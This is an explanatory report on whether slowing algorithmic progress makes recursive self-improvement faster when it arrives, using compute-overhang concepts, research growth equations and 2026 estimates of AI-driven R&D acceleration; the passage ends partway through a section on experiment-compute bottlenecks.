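# Does slowing algorithmic progress make recursive self-improvement faster or slower when it arrives?

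## What is being slowed, and what "faster" would mean

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a loop in which AI systems do AI research that produces better AI systems, which then do more research. AI already does some of this research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, showing that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Many people who expect full RSI want to slow AI progress before it arrives, but a slowdown also changes the conditions under which it arrives.

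This report compares how fast AI would improve in two scenarios once AI systems do most AI research. In the first, nobody intervenes. In the second, governments hold back work on algorithms while companies keep building data centres, so AI systems take over the research some years later. By then, developers have, say, ten times as much computing power as developers in the first scenario had at the same stage, but less advanced algorithms.

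### Compute, software and research labour

AI developers have two ways to get a better system, according to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They can use more compute, the computing power for training models, running experiments and running the finished systems. Or they can improve the software, which covers nearly everything else, including the model's structure, the training method, the data, and the programs that let a model use tools or work in several steps. Most writers call software gains "algorithmic progress" or "software progress" interchangeably. The second term is safer, since the research institute Epoch AI thinks "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer because much of the gain may come from better data.

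The remaining input is research labour, the work of finding the improvements. For now it comes mostly from people, and frontier companies employ thousands of them. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level in AI research at about today's running costs, a single frontier developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Once AI can do the research, compute supplies labour as well as experiments, and every software improvement that makes the AI researchers cheaper to run or more capable further enlarges the effective workforce.

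Researchers combine compute and software on one scale called effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency. If cleaner data and a better training method let a developer do with 100 units of compute what would have taken 1,000 a year earlier, its effective compute has grown from 100 to 1,000 without any new chips. Epoch AI's best guess is that software efficiency currently grows tenfold a year, with an 80% credible interval of 2 to 50 times. The scale is also rough because it assumes a software improvement multiplies efficiency by the same factor for small and large models, which is false for some of the most important improvements.

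Here are the two worlds in numbers, all of them invented:

| | On-schedule world | Delayed world |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 100 | 1,000 |
| Software efficiency | 1,000 | 100 |
| Effective compute when AI takes over research | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Highest possible software efficiency | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Headroom | 3 orders of magnitude | 4 orders of magnitude |

An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten. Headroom is how much further software efficiency could rise before it reaches its limits. Nobody knows where those limits are, so the million in the table is only a placeholder for the subtraction.

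The third row assumes that both worlds reach automated research at the same effective compute, so the world with ten times the hardware has a tenth of the software efficiency. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, a forum post with a simple takeoff model, uses the same idea. In that model, takeoff begins when the sum of the logarithms of investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency crosses a fixed threshold, so a world that reaches the threshold with less of one must have more of another.

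The onset of RSI, the point at which AI systems do most of AI research, is in practice a stretch of time. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes early systems speeding up research a little, intermediate ones speeding it up more, and systems near human level doing the vast majority of the work. The later stages are therefore shortened far more than the early ones. The two-world comparison treats onset as a single point to keep the arithmetic simple, which introduces little error as long as it uses the same threshold for both worlds.

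### Where the word "overhang" comes from

Much of the argument about slowdowns depends on the word "overhang", which has had several meanings. In *Why we need friendly AI* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser and the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would happen if computing power kept doubling while the algorithms for human-like intelligence proved "fiendishly difficult" to work out. When someone finally had the software, there would be a great deal of cheap hardware to run it, and copies of the new AI could spread across that hardware and quickly outnumber humans. They called this a computing overhang. The delayed world is similar, except that its algorithms come late because a government held them back rather than because they are hard to find.

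Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, from the same year, used hardware overhang as one reason to expect a fast takeoff and added a content overhang, meaning the human writing that a machine could absorb very quickly. In *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group discussion of that chapter on the forum LessWrong, one participant doubted that such resources would still be unused. Cheap hardware and readable text also help weaker systems, so developers would probably have used them up before reaching human level. The objection has held up for text, since language models were trained on much of the internet long before they could do research. But it assumes that developers are free to use whatever helps, and a slowdown takes that freedom away.

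Later definitions drifted, though AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) stayed close to the original. It described a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software arrives. In the opposite case, the software arrives before the hardware is cheap, so the first powerful systems are expensive and rare. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the term when he argued that short timelines were better because an earlier arrival would leave less of a compute overhang and so probably lead to a slower takeoff. Some readers could not tell which overhang he meant, since companies would still have plenty of room to buy more chips if timelines were short. The forum post *Taboo “compute overhang”* reported that researchers were using several incompatible definitions. Its author preferred to say that an overhang exists to the extent that developers could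 quickly scale up the largest training runs, but mainly advised defining the term or dropping it.

A compute overhang is existing compute that better software could use immediately. A software overhang is a set of known but unused techniques that could be adopted immediately. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* gives an example of a software overhang. Under Plan A, a proposal for a US–China deal, companies may research new algorithms but must publish them, and an international body decides which are too dangerous to run. The banned algorithms would accumulate, and anyone who broke the deal could start using them all almost immediately.

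A software overhang is the part of the headroom that someone has already discovered. The rest still requires research, which takes time even when AI does it. Some writers don't make this distinction. In the backfire model, for example, "software efficiency overhang" means all the remaining headroom. But the difference can be large in practice. A government that allows research but forbids using the results leaves a stock of finished techniques, whereas if it stops the research, the remaining techniques still have to be discovered.

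### Four things "faster" can mean

Suppose recursive self-improvement begins in 2028 in the on-schedule world and in 2032 in the delayed world. There are at least four ways to measure which is faster, and they may give different answers.

The simplest meaning of "faster" is that recursive self-improvement arrives earlier. The delayed world is slower in this sense by definition, but an early arrival is different from a quick takeoff. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, separately forecasts how soon AI will fully automate AI research and whether progress will then accelerate until it produces superintelligence. On the same evidence, he updates strongly towards earlier automation but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion.

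"Faster" can also mean a higher growth rate at onset, for example in orders of magnitude of effective compute per year. The backfire model measures speed this way. This rate is easy to read off an equation, but it describes only the start. Two worlds might start at the same rate, and one might slow down after three months because it runs short of good ideas.

Another measure of speed is the time between two fixed capability levels. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Plan A, uses milestones that could serve as these levels. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) defines a Superhuman AI Researcher as an AI that matches the best humans at AI research and fully automates it, and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI as one that can automate nearly all white-collar work. If getting from the first to the second took twelve months in the on-schedule world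 and four in the delayed world, the delayed world would have the faster takeoff, even though it reached the second milestone about three years later.

Finally, some people use "faster" to mean a larger total gain before the process stalls. In the table, the on-schedule world can gain three orders of magnitude from software alone, and the delayed world can gain four. The delayed world also reaches a higher effective compute, a billion rather than a hundred million, because it runs the same perfect software on ten times the hardware. That could matter a great deal for what the final systems can do, but we can't infer from it how long they will take to appear, because a larger gain may come slowly.

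From here on, takeoff speed means the third of these, the calendar time between two fixed capability levels after onset. This measure is closest to what makes a fast takeoff dangerous, which is that safety researchers, companies and governments may have too little time to notice a problem, understand it and act on it before the next level arrives. The levels must be the same in both worlds, and both worlds must be able to reach them.

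The usual terms "slow takeoff" and "fast takeoff" don't help much. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson dislikes them partly because "slow takeoff" often means a smooth curve with no sudden jump, and a smooth curve can still be very steep. A software intelligence explosion means software progress that keeps accelerating after onset with compute held fixed. A takeoff can be fast without one if AI labour multiplies the pace of research at the start and diminishing returns then gradually reduce the gain.

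### Slowing software, slowing compute, slowing both

"Slowing AI" is as ambiguous as "faster", because it can mean slowing software progress or slowing the growth of compute. Software progress slows if a rule forbids certain training methods, limits the compute for experiments, or delays the use of new models in research. Compute growth slows if governments cap chip production or data centres. If software progress slows while compute keeps growing, recursive self-improvement starts with abundant hardware and many algorithmic improvements still to be found. If only compute growth slows, developers must reach the same threshold with fewer chips and better algorithms, which leaves less room for further improvement. If both slow in the same proportion, the mix of hardware and algorithms at the start need not change, and the takeoff may simply come later.

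Algorithmic progress and compute growth are only partly separable. Researchers need compute to find better algorithms, so a cap on chips also slows software progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) builds this into a model of time horizons, the length of task that an AI system can complete at a given reliability. In the model, horizons grow in proportion to compute. Under OpenAI's compute projection, systems that can do month-long tasks with 80% reliability arrive seven years later than the simple trend would suggest. However, the model rules out a takeoff driven by software alone, so it is more useful for estimating when recursive self-improvement begins than for predicting what follows. If Epoch AI is right that much software progress comes from better data, a rule that restrains algorithms but ignores data may slow software progress much less than intended.

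These distinctions became practical in 2026. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legal speed limits to prevent full RSI. He also said Anthropic would wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). What pacing would involve is still open, and the policy writer Anton Leicht complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that "no one knows what that means". The comparison between the two worlds depends partly on whether a given version of pacing lets compute accumulate in the meantime.

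### Two intuitions about the delayed world

One intuition is that takeoff is faster with more total compute, because more hardware can run more AI researchers, more experiments, or both, which speeds up discoveries. Forethought's critique of Plan A quotes an AI Futures Project estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes the intelligence explosion about five times faster.

The other view is that research is fast while easy improvements remain and slows as they run out. On this view, the delayed world moves faster mainly because its researchers stopped early and left easier improvements undiscovered, and only secondarily because it has more hardware.

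Both intuitions suggest faster self-improvement in the delayed world, but the case they make against slowing algorithms may be weaker than it sounds. The delayed world needs its extra hardware to make up for poorer software. If that software also makes each AI researcher need ten times the compute, then ten times the compute runs the same number of researchers, and the delayed world has no advantage in labour. An extra order of magnitude of headroom matters if the on-schedule world is close to the limits of software. If those limits are ten orders of magnitude away, both worlds may pass the second capability level long before the extra headroom makes a difference.

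## How AI research feeds on itself

Both intuitions about the delayed world concern how quickly research turns into better software. Economists who study innovation have a standard equation for this, and most models of recursive self-improvement adapt it.

### The growth equation

Let A be software efficiency, g its growth rate, and R the research input, meaning the total effort that goes into finding improvements. If doubling R always doubled g, then g would equal k · R, where k is a constant.

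Real research falls short of that because people working at the same time get in each other's way. Two teams may try the same idea, or one experiment may have to wait for another to finish. Economists call this "stepping on toes" and represent it by raising R to a power λ (lambda), usually between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort multiplies growth by only about 1.5.

Improvements also get harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that developers have already taken: deleting duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from. Nobody can make those discoveries again. The equation therefore needs a term that shrinks as software improves:

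g = k · R^λ · A^(−β)

Here β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.25, the same effort produces half as much growth once a developer's software has become 16 times as efficient.

Research input has two parts, the labour of researchers (L) and the compute they use for experiments (C). Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, combine them like this:

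R = L^α · C^(1−α)

The exponent α (alpha) is the weight of labour. If α is 0.5, ten times the researchers with the same compute produce about 3.2 times the research input. The formula implies that extra labour can make up for missing compute without limit, though at a worsening rate. Some economists doubt this.

Nothing feeds back yet. As long as L consists of people, it grows only when companies hire. Once AI systems do the research, compute and better software both supply labour. L is then proportional to A · C, and R becomes proportional to (A · C)^α · C^(1−α), which simplifies to A^α · C. The growth equation is then

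g ∝ C^λ · A^(αλ − β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Better software now has two opposite effects on growth. It supplies more AI researchers, which adds αλ to the exponent of A, and it leaves harder problems for them to solve, which subtracts β.

With compute fixed, growth speeds up if αλ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. The returns to research, r, are the ratio of the two:

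r = αλ / β

r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the cumulative labour put into research doubles. If r is 1.2, doubling the cumulative labour makes software 2^1.2, or 2.3, times as efficient. The AI workforce grows by the same factor. The next doubling of cumulative labour requires only twice as much work as the last, so it takes less time. If r is 0.7, software becomes only 1.6 times as efficient, and the next doubling takes longer.

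### Ten doublings at three values of r

The table covers ten doublings of software efficiency, a gain of about a thousandfold. The assumptions are that compute stays fixed, the first doubling takes 30 days, and αλ is 0.3 (for instance, α = 0.5 and λ = 0.6). With αλ fixed, r depends only on β.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Second doubling | 33 days | 30 days | 29 days |
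| Fifth doubling | 43 days | 30 days | 26 days |
| Tenth doubling | 67 days | 30 days | 22 days |
| All ten doublings | 463 days | 300 days | 258 days |

Writers often treat r = 1 as the line between an explosion and a fizzle, and over a very long run it is. If the last column continued forever, software would become infinitely efficient after about 29 months. That is impossible, so modellers let r fall as software nears its limits. But over ten doublings, the columns on either side of r = 1 don't differ much. At r = 1.2, it takes twenty doublings, a millionfold gain, for progress to become twice as fast as it was at the start.

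The starting pace matters more. Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, which would raise research labour 900-fold. They use surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic model to estimate that software progress would immediately become 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. The exponents in the table give nearly the same answer, since 900^0.3 is 7.7.

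They take the recent doubling time of software to be three months. An eightfold speed-up cuts it to about 11 days, and the ten doublings then take just under six months at r = 0.7 and just over three months at r = 1.2. Both would be very fast. If r is below 1, the initial burst fades, but software can improve a great deal before then.

### How researchers estimate r

No one can yet observe a fully automated research company, so estimates of r come from the history of human research. When progress is steady, growth in research input just offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so λ/β equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. An analyst who can measure both rates can calculate r by discounting this ratio, because AI would multiply only the labour.

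Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collected evidence on the first of these rates for Forethought in 2025, looking at how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level of performance had fallen. In image recognition, training efficiency doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. In machine translation it doubled every four to six months, and in the video game Dota every 25 days, though over a much shorter period. For language models, they had one estimate of about eight months for training and another of 3.6 months for the cost of running a model. The first excludes improvements made after the main training run, and the second includes the effect of cheaper hardware, so they settled on six months for both. They concluded that software had probably improved faster than the number of researchers had grown, which implies that r is above 1.

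Tadepalli reports their range for r as 1 to 4 and lists several later or narrower estimates beside it. Ege Erdil and colleagues found 0.83 for computer chess. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Davidson and Houlden adjusted the historical evidence down for limited compute and up because AI researchers would become smarter as well as more numerous. They got a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

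In the table's setup, the ten doublings would take less than six months with an r of 3.6 and almost five years with an r of 0.4. Davidson and Houlden put the chance that progress accelerates after the initial speed-up at about 60%, but say they don't have much faith in the specific numbers.

Chan and colleagues work through an example based on Ho and Whitfill's figures. Averaged over three fields of AI research, these give λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software takes 76% as long as the one before. If the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

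This is a much sharper acceleration than in the r = 1.2 column, although r is only slightly higher, at about 1.4. The speed of acceleration depends on the difference between the exponents, and r is only their ratio. The example leaves out limits on compute. If labour has only half the weight in research, r falls from 1.4 to 0.7 and the acceleration disappears.

The estimate of λ is also odd because it is above 1, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of discovery. If researchers duplicated each other's work, the pace would less than double. Growing fields may benefit from shared tools and ideas, but it's more likely that the data can't separate λ from everything else that was growing at the same time.

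Chan and colleagues describe several problems with estimates of r. The estimates come from years in which compute grew very quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from hardware, and r would be lower if compute were fixed. Ho and Whitfill counted researchers from the author lists of published papers, which misses people in neighbouring fields and depends on where the analyst draws the boundary. Most estimates also use training efficiency, although the efficiency of running a model determines how many AI researchers a developer can run.

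Some omissions have the opposite effect. The estimates mostly ignore improvements made after the main training run, and better software might let researchers learn more from small experiments. More fundamentally, the equation may not apply to a workforce that grows a hundredfold in months. Economists have tested it only on technologies that improve by a few percent a year, with human workforces that grow slowly.

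The evidence supports a central guess near or somewhat above 1, but it is too weak to establish whether the true value is above or below 1. It therefore shows neither that a software intelligence explosion is certain nor that diminishing returns rule one out.

### Why a larger workforce may not be enough

In the growth equation, enough weaker researchers can always replace a stronger one. Tadepalli finds this implausible in AI research. The equation implies that a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

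Tadepalli's alternative divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary. AI progress helps in two ways. Efficiency gains reduce the compute AI needs for tasks it can already do, so the same chips support a larger AI workforce. As its capabilities improve, AI can also do tasks that only people could do before.

A software intelligence explosion needs fast enough progress both in reducing the compute each AI researcher uses and in expanding the range of tasks AI can do. If AI researchers only come to need less compute, the tasks that still require people limit overall progress, however many AI researchers there are. If AI only learns to do more tasks, the developer has to spread the same fixed compute over more work and gains no additional labour. Each kind of progress has its own returns to research, and both returns must be above 1 because the lower one eventually determines the overall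 pace.

Tadepalli pools four measures of how fast the compute required for a fixed task has been falling, and estimates that efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year. The staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The estimate of efficiency returns is the ratio of these two growth rates on a logarithmic scale, which is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

Capability is harder to measure because no one has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses time horizons from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes 50% of the time. Given METR's mix of short and long tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Tadepalli then counts only the part of this progress that comes from software, a little under half. This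 gives capability returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, the returns for capability and efficiency were both above 1 in 49% of draws. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency didn't. Tadepalli says the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The more robust finding is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of draws.

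This means an r above 1 is no longer enough for an explosion, because earlier writers' estimates of r cover only efficiency. But AI doesn't have to take over all research first. Progress can keep accelerating while people still do some of the work, as long as their share shrinks quickly enough.

At the model's central estimate, a 6% cut in the efficiency returns would bring them down to 1 and prevent an explosion. The uncertainty is far larger than 6%, so a regulator could not use this cut as a target. Slowing research is also different from lowering its returns. A rule that halves the number of researchers reduces effort and results together, and may leave r unchanged.

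Tadepalli's four efficiency measures also differ widely. Efficiency grows by 9% a year on the slowest measure and more than triples each year on the fastest. The model leaves out compute for experiments, and it doesn't separately represent AI with better research judgement than any person, which some forecasters expect to be the main driver of an explosion.

### What researchers measured in 2026

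The best outside evidence on the loop so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark results, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work.

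METR's main measure was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR considered figures as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 plausible.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for that lower figure. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

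*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, and that other causes were probably more important in late 2025. Taken literally, this means that without AI's help, Anthropic would now be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate instead of twice that rate.

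Outsiders can't easily check that guess. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could state its conclusions freely and describe what kinds of evidence were missing, but readers mostly have to trust its judgement on why AI deserves the credit. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

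Doubling the pace of overall progress may require much more than doubling research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result. Overall capability depends on training compute as well as software, so if compute grows at its old rate, software has to improve two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments matter equally in software research, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the current figure is probably higher, perhaps ten times. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times from internal models.

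Cotra's calculation depends on the exponents, which nobody knows well. Cotra assumes that α is 0.5 and leaves out stepping on toes. With the αλ of 0.3 used in the table, doubling software progress would take ten times the labour. In July, Kwa (2026) had calculated from different evidence that coding agents must have more than doubled each researcher's total output. Kwa's evidence was that Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis.

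OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, estimates that the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of individual research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code for running models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

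These figures show that AI is already raising L, but not that r is above 1. Compute and staff were growing at both companies throughout, whereas r describes what would happen if compute stayed fixed and AI supplied the extra labour. A twofold acceleration could be the start of a runaway loop or a one-time gain from good coding tools. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no strong diminishing returns or obvious bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further. That is some evidence for a runaway loop, but a year is a short time in which to notice ideas getting harder to find.

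### A gradual onset that has partly begun

In practice, AI takes over research task by task, whereas the growth equation switches from human to AI labour at a single point. Suppose research consists of steps that must be done in order, and AI makes some of them almost instant. If those steps used to take half the total time, research goes about twice as fast. If they took 90% of it, research goes about ten times as fast, and if they took 99%, about a hundred times.

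On this simple picture, Anthropic is well past the beginning but far from the end. In August, AI was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, and the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) says that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or release a system.

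Neither company has reached onset yet. Chan and colleagues also think the productivity gains are still below what an explosion would require, though newer systems are probably getting close. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July.

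Davidson and Houlden's main result changes little if AI's contribution builds up slowly from today's level. In that version of their model, progress averaged over a year could still easily be more than three times as fast as now.

A government that slowed algorithmic progress in 2027 would be intervening when AI systems already produce part of that progress. If METR's 80% figure is right, a rule that kept AI systems out of research would remove most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, even if human researchers worked as much as before. A rule that limited human research but left the AI systems running would have a much smaller effect, which would shrink each year as AI took over more of the work.

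### The case against a runaway loop

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, has argued that designing a smarter mind may get harder faster than the designer gets smarter. Self-improvement would then slow down by itself, with each round achieving less than the one before. In the equation, this would mean that β is larger than αλ. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open language models, accepts that AI speeds up research but expects losses at every step, because AI automates a fairly narrow part of the work and a thousand agents don't achieve a thousand times as much as one.

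Several of the 2026 measurements support them. If Cotra is right, Anthropic needed about ten times the research labour to make progress twice as fast. AI also does best where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of programming problems with known solutions, but they can't easily do the same for choosing a research direction, because the result may not be clear for months.

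One reply is that the growth equation already includes these losses. λ covers agents duplicating each other's work, α covers the need for experiments, and β covers ideas getting harder to find. Naam and Lambert are right that all three exist, but their size matters, and most central estimates of r are still slightly above 1. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks diminishing returns settle the matter, but the data also allow an r of 0.8, so it is weak against someone who holds that estimate.

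The other reply is that the work AI can't do keeps shrinking. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models were getting better at tasks that are hard to score, as well as at coding. In Tadepalli's model, capability improves more than three times as fast as an explosion requires. However, Tadepalli calculated this from METR's time horizons, which come mostly from software tasks with checkable answers. If AI learns research judgement much more slowly than programming, the true capability returns could be far lower, and human judgement would become the bottleneck. This seems to be the sceptics' best argument, because it undermines what looks like the most secure part of the case for an explosion.

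Even so, an r below 1 would not rule out a fast takeoff. If the initial speed-up is eightfold, an r of 0.7 still produces a thousandfold gain in software efficiency in under six months. The sceptics' case also requires a small initial speed-up. If the speed-up is only twofold, the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range, the same gain takes about 23 months, compared with 30 at the recent pace, so there is hardly any takeoff for a slowdown to make steeper.

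## How the amount of compute sets the pace

Once AI systems do the research, a developer with ten times the chips should progress faster, though probably not ten times faster. How much faster depends on what the extra chips are used for. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a forum post based on the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, divides a developer's compute among three uses: running experiments, running AI researchers, and training the next frontier model.

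### What extra chips buy

Adding researchers who work in parallel brings diminishing returns, especially when the researchers are AIs. Ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies of a model, but each copy runs no faster, and the copies are likely to produce the same ideas. If output grows with the square root of the number of researchers, ten times as many researchers produce about 3.2 times as much.

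Experiments can be run side by side, but a developer that starts a hundred at once has to choose them all before seeing any results, so some will turn out to be redundant. In the AI Futures Project's model, doubling experiment compute counts as having only about 1.6 times as much.

Larger training runs avoid the crowding that comes from adding researchers, because they make each AI researcher more capable. But time limits these runs. Each training step starts from the result of the one before, so beyond some point extra chips don't finish a run any sooner.

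The forum post treats a model's capability as a running total of training, in which each unit of compute counts for more if the developer had better algorithms when it used that compute. A developer that loses nine-tenths of its chips keeps its best model, but its progress drops to a tenth of the former pace because new training accumulates at a tenth of the old rate. Progress then partly recovers as better software gets more out of the remaining chips, and settles at about a sixth of the pace the developer would otherwise have had. By the same algebra, a developer that suddenly had ten times as many chips would at first progress ten times as fast, then settle at about six times the pace it would otherwise have had.

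### Turning the estimates into exponents

We can compare guesses about how strongly compute affects the pace of progress by expressing each as an exponent, x. If the pace is proportional to compute raised to the power x, ten times the compute makes progress 10^x times as fast.

The AI Futures Project's rule of thumb is that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, which gives an exponent of 0.70. The forum post's sixfold figure gives 0.78, and its 80% interval of 3.5-fold to 8-fold gives exponents from 0.54 to 0.90. The AI Futures Project also estimates, from interviews and surveys, that ten times the compute for experiments alone would raise research effort about 2.5-fold, an exponent of 0.40.

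Another forum estimate considers a developer that loses four-fifths of its compute. Algorithmic progress becomes about 2.2 times slower if its researchers are people, who keep working with fewer experiments, and about 3.3 times slower if they are AI systems, because the developer loses most of them too. Davidson has suggested that tripling training compute would double the speed of software progress by making the AI researchers more capable, though he says this may be too aggressive.

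| Estimate | Compute that changes | What stays fixed | Effect on pace | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, rule of thumb | Total, 10 times more | No separate input | 5 times faster | 0.70 |
| AI Futures Project's model, simulated cut | Total, 10 times less | Share of chips given to each use | 6 times slower | 0.78 |
| AI Futures Project, experiments only | Experiments, 10 times more | Researchers and training | 2.5 times faster | 0.40 |
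| Forum estimate, human research | Total, 5 times less | Number and quality of researchers | 2.2 times slower | 0.50 |
| Forum estimate, automated research | Total, 5 times less | Speed and quality of each AI researcher | 3.3 times slower | 0.75 |
| Davidson | Training, 3 times more | Compute for running AI researchers | 2 times faster | 0.63 |

These numbers measure different things, so it would be a mistake to average them. In the forum estimate for automated research, experiments contribute 0.5 to the exponent. The number of AI researchers contributes another 0.25, because labour has half the weight in research and its output grows with the square root of the number of researchers. Davidson's 0.63 includes only the effect of better training and excludes both of these contributions. He adds that if the compute for running the AI researchers also tripled, the speed-up might be threefold,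 which would make the exponent 1.

The AI Futures Project's 2.5-fold and fivefold figures look inconsistent, but one model can produce both. Suppose a tenfold cut in compute reduces research effort by a factor f, and let N be the slowdown once progress has settled. At any given capability level, the developer with fewer chips needs better software to make up for them. In the forum post's model, that software is 10/N times as efficient. The developer has therefore already used more of the easy ideas, which slows it further:

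N = f · (10/N)^β

N = (f · 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If f is 2.5 and β is 1, close to the historical figure in Chan and colleagues' example, N is 5. With the same f, N would be close to 2.5 if β were near zero and close to 10 if β were very large.

So the fivefold rule may already include some of the benefit of having easier ideas left to find. Treating it as the effect of hardware alone and then adding a separate bonus for undiscovered algorithms risks counting that benefit twice.

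All of these figures rest on judgement. In the forum post, the effect of experiment compute comes from a poll of AI researchers, and the largest uncertainty is how fast software is improving now. The simulated slowdown is somewhat smaller, about fivefold, if the cut comes two years before AI fully automates coding. But the model assumes that a developer never has to restart training from scratch, and restarting would hurt a developer with few chips the most. A range of roughly 0.5 to 0.9 for total compute seems reasonable, though the estimates partly draw on the same small group of forecasters.

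### When experiments are the bottleneck

The growth equation lets extra labour make up for missing experiments without limit. Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion reject this. Researchers usually can't work out in advance which training method will succeed, so they have to run the experiment. Once every experiment is as well designed as it can be, additional researchers have little to add. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) expresses the objection with a formula that economists use for production:

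R = [α · L^ρ + (1 − α) · C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

L is research labour, C is experiment compute, and α is the weight of labour, here 0.5. The new parameter, ρ (rho), determines how easily labour and compute can replace each other. At ρ = 0, the formula reduces to the one in the growth equation.

Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ). It measures how much firms change their mix of two inputs when the inputs' relative price changes. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case ρ is negative.

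Because L and C are complements, R has a ceiling when compute is fixed. As L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and only the compute term remains. If L and C both equal 1 today, the ceiling is 2^(1/|ρ|). Forethought treats R as the pace of software progress, so even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers, that pace could not exceed about 6 times today's at ρ = −0.4, or about 30 times at ρ = −0.2.

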